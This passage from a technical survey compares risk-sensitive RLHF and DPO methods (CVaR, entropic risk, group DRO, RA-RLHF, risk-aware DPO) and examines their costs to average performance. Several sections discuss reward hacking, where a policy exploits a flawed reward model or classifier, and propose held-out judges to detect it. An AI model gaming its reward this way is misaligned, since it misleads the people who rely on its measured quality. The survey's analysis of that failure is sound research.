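The uneven policy, with nine rewards of 1 for each −5, has an entropic risk of −2.72 at λ = 1. Estimates from 15 samples average about −2.04, mainly because one batch in five contains no −5 and gives an estimate of 1. With 100 samples, the bias falls from 0.68 to about 0.05. Estimates for a steady policy have no such bias because its reward never varies. Small samples therefore make risky policies look better than they are, and training at a given λ may produce a less cautious policy than the one that maximizes the true objective. A less cautious policy reduces both the measured loss in average reward and the protection against low rewards.

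CVaR estimated from a batch errs in the same direction. With ten samples and α = 0.1, the estimate is the worst reward in the batch, which for the uneven policy is −2.9 on average, while the true CVaR is −5. Levy and colleagues bound this bias by a term of order 1/√(αn) for batches of n, though in their experiments with linear image classifiers it was negligible even at batches of ten. Their results probably differ from this example because of how rare and how extreme the bad outcomes are. A cut-off learned over many batches can avoid the bias. Horwitz and colleagues treat the bias as zero for CVaR for this reason, but acknowledge in a footnote that estimating the cut-off from m samples leaves a bias of order 1/m.

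For entropic risk, Horwitz and colleagues correct the bias during training. They estimate the leading term above from the m samples already drawn, keep a running average of that estimate, and subtract it from each policy update. The running average changes faster than the policy, so it stays close to the current bias. They describe this as a Stackelberg game, with the policy as leader and the running average as follower. With step sizes that shrink over time, the remaining bias is of order 1/m² instead of 1/m. With well-chosen fixed step sizes, the error is of order 1/m^1.5.

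In a small simulated preference game where each response has a fixed strength, training without the tracker levelled off at a squared error of about 10⁻⁴ at m = 15, while training with it reached about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The paper reports this as a 50-fold improvement in the text and roughly 100-fold in a figure caption. The advantage nearly disappeared by m = 130, and at the largest batches, up to 500, the tracker was very slightly worse because it adds noise. The error is the squared distance from the intended equilibrium, so the simulation shows more accurate training but doesn't measure average win rate.

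The correction is weakest when disasters are rare. For the uneven policy at m = 15, it would average about 0.23, a third of the actual bias, because a batch without a −5 has no variance and so gets a correction of zero. Any other formula that uses only the samples would also miss outcomes that they don't contain.

### What the convergence theorems establish

Horwitz and colleagues also prove how quickly training approaches the risk-adjusted equilibrium, the policy that is its own best reply when both players use the risk-adjusted preferences and are subject to the KL penalty. With a constant step size, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a fixed proportion at each step until it levels off. A smaller step size reduces the part of the remaining distance that comes from random noise. The rest comes from bias in the estimated risk, and more training does not remove it.

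Another theorem covers learning from a fixed set of n preference comparisons. The KL divergence between the true equilibrium and the learned one falls in proportion to 1/n, so twice the data halves the bound. Risk aversion multiplies it:

| Risk measure | Factor in the bound | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic risk | e^(4λ) | 55 at λ = 1; about 3,000 at λ = 2; 485 million at λ = 5 |
| CVaR | 1/α² | 16 at α = 0.25; 100 at α = 0.1 |

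(In this theorem they write the tail fraction as 1 − α, whereas in their experiments it is α.)

Horwitz and colleagues conclude that risk sensitivity "introduces no additional sample-complexity bottleneck". That is true of the rate in n, the number of samples, but the other factors in the bound can matter far more. The bound grows with the cube of the number of possible responses, which is enormous for a language model. It also scales with 1/β², compared with 1/β in a risk-neutral analysis that they cite. Their language-model experiments set the entropic parameter to 5 and 10, values at which the bound is uninformative for any realistic dataset. For preference models built from deep networks, their separate bound on how well training results generalise falls only with 1/√n. Actual data needs may be much lower, since these are worst-case limits, and they list several places where they expect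 to tighten them.

All of this rests on a condition called strong monotonicity, which ensures that the updates keep pulling the policy towards a single point. In an ordinary preference game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the preference terms cancel in the relevant calculation and only the pull of the KL penalty, β, is left. Risk adjustment adds a part that doesn't cancel. Let d be the largest distortion it can cause, measured as an eigenvalue. The condition is

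μ = β − 2d > 0.

The sample bound varies with 1/μ², so a distortion of 0.03 at β = 0.1 cuts μ to 0.04 and makes the bound 6.25 times larger. The distortion can also be negative, in which case μ exceeds β and risk aversion speeds up learning.

At μ = 0, convergence is slower, and the guarantee covers the average of the policies visited during training instead of the last one. When μ is negative, Horwitz and colleagues say that the policy will generally cycle, and they expect the fast convergence, the bias correction and the 1/n rate to fail together. They add that risk-sensitive equilibria differ most from risk-neutral ones in this range. The theory is therefore most reliable where β is large compared with the distortion. A large β also holds both policies near the starting model, which by itself keeps any loss in average performance small.

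These theorems bound the distance to the risk-adjusted equilibrium, not the loss in average performance, and that equilibrium may have a lower average win rate than the risk-neutral one. A small KL divergence guarantees that the learned policy's average is close to the equilibrium's. At a divergence of 0.02, their win rates against any fixed opponent differ by at most 10 percentage points. But if the equilibrium's average win rate is 5 points below the risk-neutral one's, better convergence brings the learned policy's shortfall closer to 5 points rather than to zero.

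### Why the measured average can rise

Risk-sensitive training sometimes produces higher average performance than risk-neutral training. This can happen in at least three ways even when the two objectives conflict, and each shows up differently in the data.

**Less overfitting.** A risk-neutral learner picks the policy with the best average on its training sample, and a policy with variable results is more likely to top that list by luck. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, study training against the worst reweighting of n training examples, where the weights may differ from equal weights only by a small distance ρ/n. For losses that vary enough, they show that this is the same as minimising

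average training loss + √(2ρ × variance of the loss / n).

The second term is roughly how much chance in sampling could have improved the first term, the training average, so the sum of the two can predict test performance better than the training average alone.

Suppose a learner must choose between a policy with a steady reward of 0.55 and a variable policy that passes half the time, and it has 20 samples of the variable one. The steady policy is better, but 25% of the time the variable one passes at least 12 of the 20 tests and has the higher training average. With the variance penalty at ρ = 1, the variable policy needs at least 14 passes to be chosen, which happens only 6% of the time, so the penalty raises the expected true average. If the variable policy instead passes 60% of the time, it is the better choice. The risk-neutral learner chooses it in 60% of samples, but the penalised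 learner does so in only 25%. Whether the penalty helps therefore depends on whether variable policies tend to be worse than they look in the samples or really are better than the steady one.

Duchi and Namkoong find that their method can do better or worse than ordinary training. It converges faster in a constructed example and improves test performance on several classification problems, especially harder ones with high variance. It does better on rare classes and slightly worse on common ones. In classical estimation problems where the model is correctly specified, it is less efficient than ordinary training.

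Duchi and Namkoong's theory offers limited support for a fixed risk parameter. In their method, the allowed reweighting of the training examples shrinks as the dataset grows, so the penalty shrinks too. With ρ = 3 and 10,000 examples, the weights can be at most a distance of 0.0003 from equal weighting. CVaR at α = 0.1 allows a distance of 4.5 by the same measure, however large the dataset. A gain from reduced overfitting should therefore disappear with more data, and a fixed α may then lower average performance.

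To check for this, researchers can compare the two models' average rewards on the training prompts and on new prompts from the same source. If the risk-sensitive model scores lower than the risk-neutral one on the training prompts but higher on the new ones, it has overfitted less. Its advantage on new prompts should also shrink as researchers add training prompts, and a simpler remedy, such as stopping risk-neutral training earlier, may produce the same gain. If there is no trade-off, the models' average rewards should match on the training prompts too, and keep matching as the data grow.

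CVaR over prompts also equals the lowest average over all mixes of the training prompts in which no prompt has more than 1/α times its original weight, which is how Levy and colleagues define it. Training on it therefore prepares the model for a test set with more hard prompts.

In the earlier example with 80% easy and 20% hard prompts, training on the worst fifth lowered the average from 80% to 76%. If half of the test prompts are hard, the same risk-averse model averages 62.5% and the risk-neutral one 57.5%, so a loss of 4 points becomes a gain of 5. The two models have equal averages when a third of the prompts are hard.

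Researchers can tell whether a gain in average performance depends on the test mix by scoring each type of prompt separately and reweighting the scores to match the training mix. A model that avoids the trade-off should do at least as well as the baseline on every type, so its average wouldn't fall under any mix. Testing on several sets of harder prompts can't show this unless easy prompts are included too.

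A policy trained for CVaR may exploit a flawed reward model less than a risk-neutral one does, because raising the score of a response already above the cut-off doesn't improve its objective. Suppose risk-neutral training reaches an average learned reward of 0.95 and a true quality of 0.60, while risk-averse training reaches 0.85 and 0.75. Measured by the learned reward, risk-averse training lowers average performance by 0.10, but human judges would see a gain of 0.15.

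The opposite is also possible, because low scores include good responses that the reward model has misjudged, and a method that concentrates on low scores will base much of its training on those mistakes. Below the cut-off, CVaR training can also weight reward more heavily against the KL penalty than risk-neutral training does, which gives it more scope to exploit the reward model's errors there.

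Evaluation by judges that were not used in training can reveal the difference. Horwitz and colleagues propose this check, treating a marked drop in scores from unseen preference models as a sign of reward hacking. Comparing the risk-averse model with earlier checkpoints of the risk-neutral run is more informative. If a checkpoint matches the risk-averse model in both quality and distance from the starting model, the gain came from optimising less, and early stopping would have achieved it without a risk measure. If no checkpoint matches, and the average learned reward is no lower, the evidence that there is no trade-off is much stronger.

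## Earlier experiments on classifiers and on groups of annotators

Researchers measured how much worst-case training lowers the average performance of classifiers before applying it to language models. A classifier can score well on average by learning a shortcut that fails on a small group of examples. If most waterbirds in the training photographs have water behind them, a model can classify the bird by its background and be wrong mainly on the few waterbirds shown on land.

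### Group DRO and its cost on three datasets

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the average loss of the worst-served group instead of the average loss over all examples. It needs a group label for every training example, but the finished model doesn't see the labels. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a version that works on large networks. It keeps a weight for each group and repeats four steps:

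1. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it, and compute the model's loss on that example.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(step size × loss).
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Update the model on the example, in proportion to the group's new weight.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and one group's loss is 0.8 higher. With a step size of 0.01, after 100 draws from each group, the higher-loss group has about 69% of the weight and the other has 31%. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which trained on whichever group currently had the highest loss, was unstable in some settings.

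The experiments used standard image and language models, fine-tuned on three datasets. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and only 56 show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the model predicts hair colour from photographs of celebrities, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", so the smallest group consists of sentences that contain such a word but follow from the other sentence (1,521 of 206,175).

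| Dataset | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy falls by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 percentage points, while worst-group accuracy rises by 28, 41 and 11 points. Sagawa and colleagues call this "a small cost in average accuracy", which seems fair, but the drops are well outside the sampling error of at most 0.3 points on each average. They may also be underestimates, because every run, including ordinary training, was stopped at the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. A developer who cared only about the average would stop at the epoch with the best average accuracy instead. In another of their CelebA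 runs, ordinary training averaged 95.8%, which would make the CelebA drop 2.9 points.

The smallest groups hardly affect these averages. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so a 28-point gain on them adds about 0.3 points to the average, and small losses on the common groups outweigh it. (Unlike CVaR over individual errors, group DRO can conflict with average accuracy, because it compares the error rates of whole groups.)

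### When a large model fits all its training data

Those results come from models that could not fit their training data perfectly. When trained to convergence with standard settings, models from both ordinary training and group DRO classified almost every training example correctly, including those in the worst group. On new CelebA photographs, average accuracy was 94.8% with ordinary training and 94.7% with group DRO, and worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both. Group DRO barely lowered average accuracy because the two methods had produced nearly equivalent models. A model with no loss on any training example has already minimised both the average and the worst-group loss, and it makes errors only on new data.

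Sagawa and colleagues kept the model from fitting the training data perfectly by stopping early or by raising the usual penalty on large network weights by a factor of 1,000 or more. The model then has to make some training errors, and the objective determines which groups they fall on. With the strong penalty on CelebA, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 37.8% under ordinary training to 86.7%, but lowered average accuracy from 95.8% to 93.5%.

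On Waterbirds, under the strong penalty, group DRO had a higher average accuracy than ordinary training (96.6% against 95.7%) and a much higher worst-group accuracy (84.6% against 21.3%). But the penalty lowers the average accuracy of ordinary training, which was 97.3% at standard settings. Compared with that better baseline, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 25 points higher and its average 0.7 points lower. Sagawa and colleagues then added C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the group's size and C a constant, to allow for small groups overfitting more. This raised worst-group accuracy by another 6 points, to 90.5%, but lowered the average by another 2.9 points, to 93.7%.

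In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) explain why reweighting training examples can leave a model performing no better or worse than empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training on the average loss. Their argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with squared-error loss and more parameters than training examples. Each update adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters. The example weights change these multiples but not the directions in which the parameters can move. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one point that the parameters can reach by moving in those directions fits every example.

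For instance, suppose a model has three parameters that start at zero, and two training examples: input (1, 0, 0) with target 1, and input (0, 1, 0) with target 2. The third parameter never changes, so any weighting of the examples that reduces the error to zero produces the parameters (1, 2, 0). In a small test on six images of handwritten digits, ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

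The paper extends the result to very wide neural networks and proves a similar one for linear classifiers with logistic loss. Penalizing the parameters makes a difference only if it leaves a substantial training error. Under squared error, if a wide network's training loss falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most order √ε.

These proofs assume linear models or very wide, fully connected networks, trained for a long time. That may be why one of Sagawa and colleagues' results doesn't match them. On Waterbirds at standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both fitted the training data perfectly and had equal average accuracy, but group DRO scored 76.9% on the worst group, against 60.0% for ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly, which is hard to reconcile with a 17-point gap.

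Later results were less encouraging than those on the original three datasets. Zhai and colleagues cite two large comparisons on real applications in which reweighting methods mostly failed to beat ordinary training, even with early stopping. Reweighting can also lower both average and worst-group accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled the six MultiNLI groups equally often, average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.2% and worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%.

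For language models, the result matters most for methods that train repeatedly on a fixed set of examples. The choice of weights is more likely to affect the final policy in reinforcement learning, because training keeps sampling new responses and the KL penalty usually stops the policy from reaching the top reward on every prompt.

### Groups of annotators who disagree

A single reward model trained on all annotators' choices tends to learn the majority's preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) simulated two groups of annotators in a ratio of 10 to 1. The reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

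The method first assigns each annotator to whichever of two reward models better predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its own annotators, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Then, at every policy update, it trains only on the reward model of the group whose reward is currently lowest.

The experiments used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the responses. The fairest baseline is a policy trained with one reward model on an even mix of the two groups. MaxMin-RLHF had a higher win rate than this baseline for both groups in each of the three pairs tested. The mean win rate over the two groups was 4.8, 1.4 and 2.4 points higher, and the lower of the two win rates was 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points higher.

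These figures show no loss of performance, but the evidence is weak. The test used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The baseline also had only one reward model, so the gain may come from learning two separate rewards rather than from favouring the worse-off group. Training a policy on the average of the same two reward models would distinguish between these explanations.

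Chakraborty and colleagues report larger gains over baselines trained on lopsided mixes, up to 6.2 points in the mean for the one pair where they give it. But those baselines were trained on a different mix of annotators, so the comparison isn't on equal data. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. The single-reward policy wrote long positive reviews, while the max-min policy wrote short positive ones. A review can easily be both positive and short, so the two preferences conflicted little.

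*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* applies group DRO to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. The main test used IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed margin between the two responses, to train Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary IPO on the worst-served country.

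The paper doesn't tabulate the average over countries, so these results can't settle whether there was a tax. The authors do expect one in some cases. They warn that the worst-group objective may be too conservative, and they propose minimising

(1 − χ) × average loss + χ × worst-group loss,

where χ sets the degree of caution. They leave the choice of χ to future work.

Their theory suggests that the survey test need not involve a trade-off. Each prompt names the country, so a sufficiently flexible policy can answer for each country separately, and the paper proves that the ordinary optimum is then also optimal for the worst group. In MaxMin-RLHF, by contrast, one policy has to satisfy both groups without information about which one is asking, so their preferences can conflict even at the optimum.

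### Preference data that differs from the test data

Other methods protect against a change in the data without specifying any groups. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) reweights the examples in each training batch to make the loss as high as possible, but moves at most a share ρ of the total weight. In a batch of ten with ρ = 0.2, the two easiest examples lose all their weight, and the hardest example's weight rises from 10% to 30%. The method doesn't cap any single example's weight, so at ρ = 0.9 the hardest example gets all the weight in the batch.

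They trained on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs, and tested on other datasets. For reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on the RewardBench test was:

| ρ | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% |
| 0.6 | 56.2% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% |

Mild reweighting did not lower average accuracy, but strong reweighting lowered it to chance level. Mandal and colleagues attribute this drop to demanding robustness against too wide a range of shifts. Labelling errors probably contribute, because a pair with the wrong label often has the highest loss in its batch. The effect also varied by task. At ρ = 0.2, accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, while accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 45.0% to 42.5%.

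In reinforcement learning with these reward models, ρ made almost no difference. Accuracy on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs stayed between 59.6% and 60.3%, against 59.8% for ordinary training. Even the policy trained with the failed reward model from ρ = 1.0 scored 59.8%. Since a failed reward model didn't change the score, the training or the test is probably too weak to show whether changing ρ helps or hurts.

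With DPO, robust training raised accuracy even on the training distribution, from 60.9% to 64.5% at ρ = 1.0. On MT Bench, one of the two outside datasets, accuracy peaked at 64.4% at ρ = 0.4, compared with 61.1% for ordinary DPO. On the other, HHH Alignment, it rose from 69.2% to 70.6% at ρ = 0.8, then dropped to 64.5% at ρ = 1.0. These gains in average accuracy are possible even when ordinary DPO is trained to its optimum, because DPO minimises a smooth loss and not the number of wrongly ordered pairs. The robust models may also simply have trained faster, since hard pairs produce larger updates. Trying several learning rates for ordinary DPO would test this.

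Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, show the trade-off more directly. They trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then tested it as the preferences shifted towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the test preferences were close to the training ones, and their two robust methods did better as the gap widened. Their theory also suggests that the robust methods may need more data. The proven bound on their error shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size, compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO, so halving the bound takes 16 times the data instead of 4. They say a better rate for the robust methods may be possible.

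Xu and colleagues' results on larger models favour robustness, but the baseline looks weak. One of their methods, KLDPO, weights each pair in proportion to exp(loss/τ), the same weighting as entropic risk with λ = 1/τ. With τ = 0.01, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 42% on six general benchmarks after KLDPO, against 37% after DPO. Most of the gain came from mathematics (22% against 3%) and instruction following (75% against 62%), while KLDPO scored lower on a test of multi-step reasoning (36% against 44%). DPO left the 8-billion-parameter model worse at mathematics than the 3-billion one, which scored 8%. DPO had probably damaged the larger model, and KLDPO may have scored higher because it did less damage.

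Two papers from 2026 also report little or no loss on average. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* trains a policy to win even if the true preference probabilities differ somewhat from the estimated ones. In small problems with explicit preference tables, the policy had a higher worst-case value than NashMD, a risk-neutral preference-game method, on every prompt. External language-model judges preferred it in five of six summarisation set-ups, with "comparable nominal performance", meaning similar performance under the estimated preferences. If the methods were equally good and the set-ups independent, five or more wins out of six would happen by chance 11% of the time.

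*APPA* (2026), which trains on groups whose data stay in separate places, argues that max-min training ignores every group but the worst at each step. It gives all groups some weight at every step and reports better average and worst-group alignment. This favors softer weighting over max-min training, but measuring the performance tax requires a comparison with training on the average. Group DRO is also still used in preference games, where Horwitz and colleagues tested variants of it.

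### Rare failures inside a group

Protecting the worst group doesn't necessarily make rare bad responses less likely. If a chatbot abuses one user in a thousand in each of five countries, and the countries' losses are otherwise equal, there is no worst group for group DRO to prioritize. Group DRO would not lower average performance in this case, but it would give no extra protection either.

The classifier results are more informative when developers know which prompts lead to failures and can, for example, label requests about self-harm as a separate group. As with waterbirds on land, better performance on that group would barely raise the overall average, so even a slight loss on ordinary requests could lower it.

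Methods that learn from fixed preference pairs also can't give more weight to failures missing from their data, and the data may not include a failure that the policy produces once in a thousand attempts. The usual test checks whether the model ranks the better of two given responses higher. It can miss such failures too, because the policy may write something unlike either response.

Sampling from the trained policy would catch these failures, but only with far more responses than were typically judged in these studies. If one response in a thousand is a failure, a test with one response to each of 50 prompts would find no failures 95% of the time. About 3,000 responses are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and many more are needed to compare the failure rates of two models.

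## Experiments with text generators and learned rewards

A method that samples from the policy during training can correct failures that a fixed set of preference pairs doesn't contain. Chaudhary and colleagues applied this idea to risk-averse fine-tuning in a 2024 NeurIPS paper and called their method risk-averse RLHF, or RA-RLHF. They report that it beat ordinary RLHF both on the most negative and toxic prompts and on average over all prompts.

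### RA-RLHF on film reviews and toxic comments

In the film-review task, each training iteration draws the openings of 128 reviews, generates a continuation of each, and scores it by its reward minus the KL penalty. RA-RLHF updates the model on all 128 continuations for the first 30 iterations. It then reduces that number at a constant rate by leaving out the highest-scoring ones, until it uses only the lowest-scoring 52 at iteration 185 of 194 (α = 0.4). In a toxicity task with α = 0.2, it reaches its final 26 of 128 at iteration 274 of 288.

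The gradual start adapts a schedule that Greenberg and colleagues designed to counter blindness to success. As a further precaution, training begins from a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text, so good continuations are common from the start. The schedule also makes training milder than it would be at a constant α, because the full risk level applies only to about the last 5% of iterations. Over the whole run, the updates use about 73% of the samples in the film task and 62% in the toxicity task.

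Chaudhary and colleagues used GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, for three tasks: continuing film reviews in a positive tone, and continuing Wikipedia discussion comments and web text without toxicity. They repeated the film task on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. A public sentiment or toxicity classifier supplied the reward. The GPT-2 baseline was ordinary RLHF with the same starting model, batch size, learning rate and number of iterations, so the comparison is fair by the standards set out earlier.

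| Task and model | Tail score | Average score, all prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 → −0.44 | – | 44.3 → 47.4 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 → 2.06 | – | – |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 2.56 → 2.83 | 4.29 → 4.58 | 147.3 → 155.2 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 → −1.11 | 1.01 → 1.24 | 22.1 → 23.0 |

(Each cell gives ordinary RLHF first and RA-RLHF second. Higher scores and lower perplexity are better. A dash marks a comparison without tabulated figures for both methods.)

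RA-RLHF has the better tail score in every row. On film reviews with GPT-2, the gain of 0.72 is about twice its standard error over three training runs, while on the two toxicity tasks the gains are five to ten times their standard errors. The tail covers the prompts that scored worst to begin with, but for the toxicity tasks it probably includes a large share of the prompts, because the printed cut-off of +5 is above the untuned model's average score of 3.58 on web text.

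The evidence on average performance is weaker. Chaudhary and colleagues write that their policies "actually perform better than a traditional RLHF-tuned policy over all prompts". The two comparisons reported in tables each come from one training run. For GPT-2 on film reviews and Wikipedia comments, the support comes from plots that show RA-RLHF ahead across the range of prompts, most clearly on the worst ones.

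Harder test prompts may explain part of the higher average, but they don't seem to explain all of it. In both toxicity tasks, 30% of the training prompts and 50% of the test prompts were toxic, and a method that concentrates on bad cases should benefit from that shift. On web text, in the only run with both tail and average scores, the tail score rose by 0.39 and the average by 0.29. If the tail is the toxic half of the test set, the other half gained 0.19, and the average gain would still be 0.25 if only 30% of the test prompts were toxic, as in training.

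More likely, the two methods had moved the model different distances from its starting point, or ordinary RLHF had not finished improving. The average scores leave out the KL penalty, so in theory a risk-averse policy can score higher by moving further from the starting model. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the higher perplexity to "more aggressive adjustments". A run of ordinary RLHF with a looser KL target would show whether it could reach the same average reward at the same perplexity.

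The GPT-J runs were almost certainly unfinished. A 24-hour limit on the hardware stopped them after 70% of the training data, and memory limits forced a batch size of 8. RA-RLHF averaged 1.24 on GPT-J, lower than the 1.57 it reached at α = 0.4 on GPT-2, a model a fiftieth of the size. The reference model was a fine-tuned GPT-2, also because of memory limits, so the KL penalty pulled GPT-J towards a weaker model instead of its own starting point. These runs show which method improved faster under those conditions, but they are weak evidence of where either would end up.

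### What the classifiers could not measure

In these experiments, the classifiers that provided the training reward, one for sentiment in film reviews and one for toxicity, also measured average performance in the test. A higher average could therefore mean that the model wrote better text or that it got better at exploiting the classifier.

In one printed example, the prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off after "The acting". The RA-RLHF model continued "was fantastic and I loved", and went on to praise the film. The classifier gave this continuation 0.69, against −1.50 for the one from ordinary RLHF. A reader would probably find the sudden change of opinion odd. The continuation meets the task's stated goal of positive sentiment, but the score doesn't distinguish a coherent positive review from one that contradicts its own opening.

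Perplexity, which is independent of the reward, got worse by 4% to 7% in all three comparisons. For GPT-2 on film reviews, it was 39.6 before reinforcement learning, 44.3 after ordinary RLHF and 47.4 after RA-RLHF. RA-RLHF therefore has an alignment tax of 7.8 points and a performance tax of 3.1. The performance tax is about five times its standard error, so the loss of fluency is statistically clearer than the gain in the tail on the same task.

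It is hard to say how much the increase in perplexity matters to a user. Chaudhary and colleagues measured perplexity on fixed, positive passages written by people, so the figures don't show whether the model's own text reads well, and nobody rated the continuations for quality. They call the increase marginal and argue that it doesn't compromise performance, which may be right.

The diversity results are mixed. The measure is the number of distinct words, word pairs and three-word sequences, each as a share of text length. RA-RLHF used slightly fewer distinct words than ordinary RLHF in all three GPT-2 tasks (0.874 against 0.887 on film reviews). For pairs and three-word sequences, the two methods were nearly equal on film reviews and web text, and RA-RLHF scored higher on Wikipedia comments (0.956 against 0.922 for pairs). RA-RLHF also generated about as many tokens as ordinary RLHF, or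 more, and did not repeat "great great great" to raise its score. These checks rule out the crudest forms of reward hacking, but the diversity figures cover only the tail prompts, so they don't show whether diversity changed on ordinary ones.

The age and size of the models also limit the result. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021, and neither answers questions or follows instructions reliably. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that they studied text continuation, not question answering. Because these models have little reasoning or instruction-following ability to lose, the experiments can't test whether risk-sensitive fine-tuning reduces it. The tasks are also easier than an assistant's, which involve refusing some requests and fulfilling others. Here, a shift towards cheerful or polite wording helps on nearly every prompt, so the model need not divide its capacity between good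 and bad prompts.

RA-RLHF also fixes one risk level for each trained model, whereas the later method of Liu and colleagues trains a single model for many.

### Static and nested risk

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies risk aversion to each token, the word or part of a word that a model generates at each step. The method builds on DPO, which doesn't generate fresh samples during training and so has no batch of them to sort.

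A static risk measure, such as the one behind RA-RLHF, applies to the total reward of a finished response. A nested measure works backwards from the last step. It replaces the uncertain reward of that step with a single cautious value, adds this value to the reward of the step before, and repeats this until it reaches the first step.

Suppose a response has two steps, and each earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. The average total is 1. The worst half of the totals consists of equal parts 0 and 1, so the static CVaR at 0.5 is 0.5. The nested CVaR averages the worse half of the outcomes at each step, working backward from the last. That half is worth 0 at both steps, so the nested CVaR is 0. With 100 such steps, the average total is 50 and the static CVaR is about 46, because the 1s and 0s mostly balance out. The nested CVaR is still 0, because it counts only the worse half at every step.

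A nested CVaR can therefore be far more cautious than a static one at the same α, and the difference can grow as responses get longer. For entropic risk, the nested and static versions are equal if λ is the same at every step and later rewards are not discounted. This is because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so working backwards one step at a time gives the same result as using the total reward.

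Zhang and colleagues prefer nested measures because the best policy under a static measure may depend on past events as well as the current state. For example, an agent that has had bad luck is probably in the tail, so its next choice affects the CVaR, while a lucky agent's next choice may not. This is a problem for a robot controller that sees only its current position. It seems less serious for a language model, which reads the prompt and everything it has written so far before choosing each token.

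### Risk-aware DPO and drift from the starting model

Call u the margin between the preferred and rejected responses that ordinary DPO trains on. Risk-aware DPO subtracts a second quantity:

loss = −log σ(u − β × [drift on the rejected response − drift on the preferred response]),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. To compute the drift, they take log(π_ref/π) for each token that could come next, where π_ref is the starting model and π the trained one. They summarise these log ratios at each position with a risk measure and add up the positions.

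If the summary is an average weighted by the starting model's probabilities, the drift is a sum of KL divergences and the method becomes token-level DPO (TDPO), an earlier method. Zhang and colleagues use CVaR or entropic risk instead. Suppose the starting model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and training changes these to 0.99 and 0.01. The average log ratio is 0.14. CVaR over the worst tenth counts only the second token, whose log ratio is 2.3, 16 times the average. The method therefore reacts strongly when training has nearly eliminated something the starting model would occasionally write.

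This risk differs from the rare harm that RA-RLHF targets. In this loss, a bad outcome is a token that training has made much less likely, whatever the token means. An insult adds no drift if the starting model would have produced it just as often, but a toxic phrase that training has nearly eliminated counts as a large risk. Zhang and colleagues write that their goal is to stop fine-tuning from impairing a model's reasoning and decision-making, and that the method may not be fully effective for moderating harmful content.

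The experiments used GPT-2 Large, trained on film reviews, and Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's HH dataset. That dataset contains 170,000 dialogues, each with two final responses and a human's choice between them. All methods used the same main hyperparameters. The two main measures were drift, the KL divergence summed over tokens, and preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model's implied reward is higher for the preferred response.

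On film reviews, Risk-aware DPO had lower drift than TDPO, with similar or higher preference accuracy. On the dialogues, Zhang and colleagues report that a second version of their method almost always had higher accuracy and the least drift. This version multiplies the drift term by a weight between 0.3 and 0.9 and stops that term from changing the drift on preferred responses during training. When they repeated the 1.4-billion-parameter experiment with three random seeds, accuracy was only comparable to TDPO's, though drift stayed low and training was more stable. The repeated runs are better evidence than the single ones, and they suggest that the method reduces drift at about the same accuracy.

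The formula also nearly guarantees lower drift at the same weight. The CVaR of the log ratios is never smaller than their average, so replacing the average with CVaR increases the penalty for drift. TDPO with a higher weight might do as well. Zhang and colleagues ran both methods at four weights, which helps, but they didn't make the key comparison of accuracy at equal drift.

Preference accuracy is not independent of training, because the loss is built to increase the same margin that accuracy counts. It also says nothing about the text that the model writes by itself. For that, Zhang and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares responses to a set of instructions with those of a reference system. After a correction for length, the win rates were:

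| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
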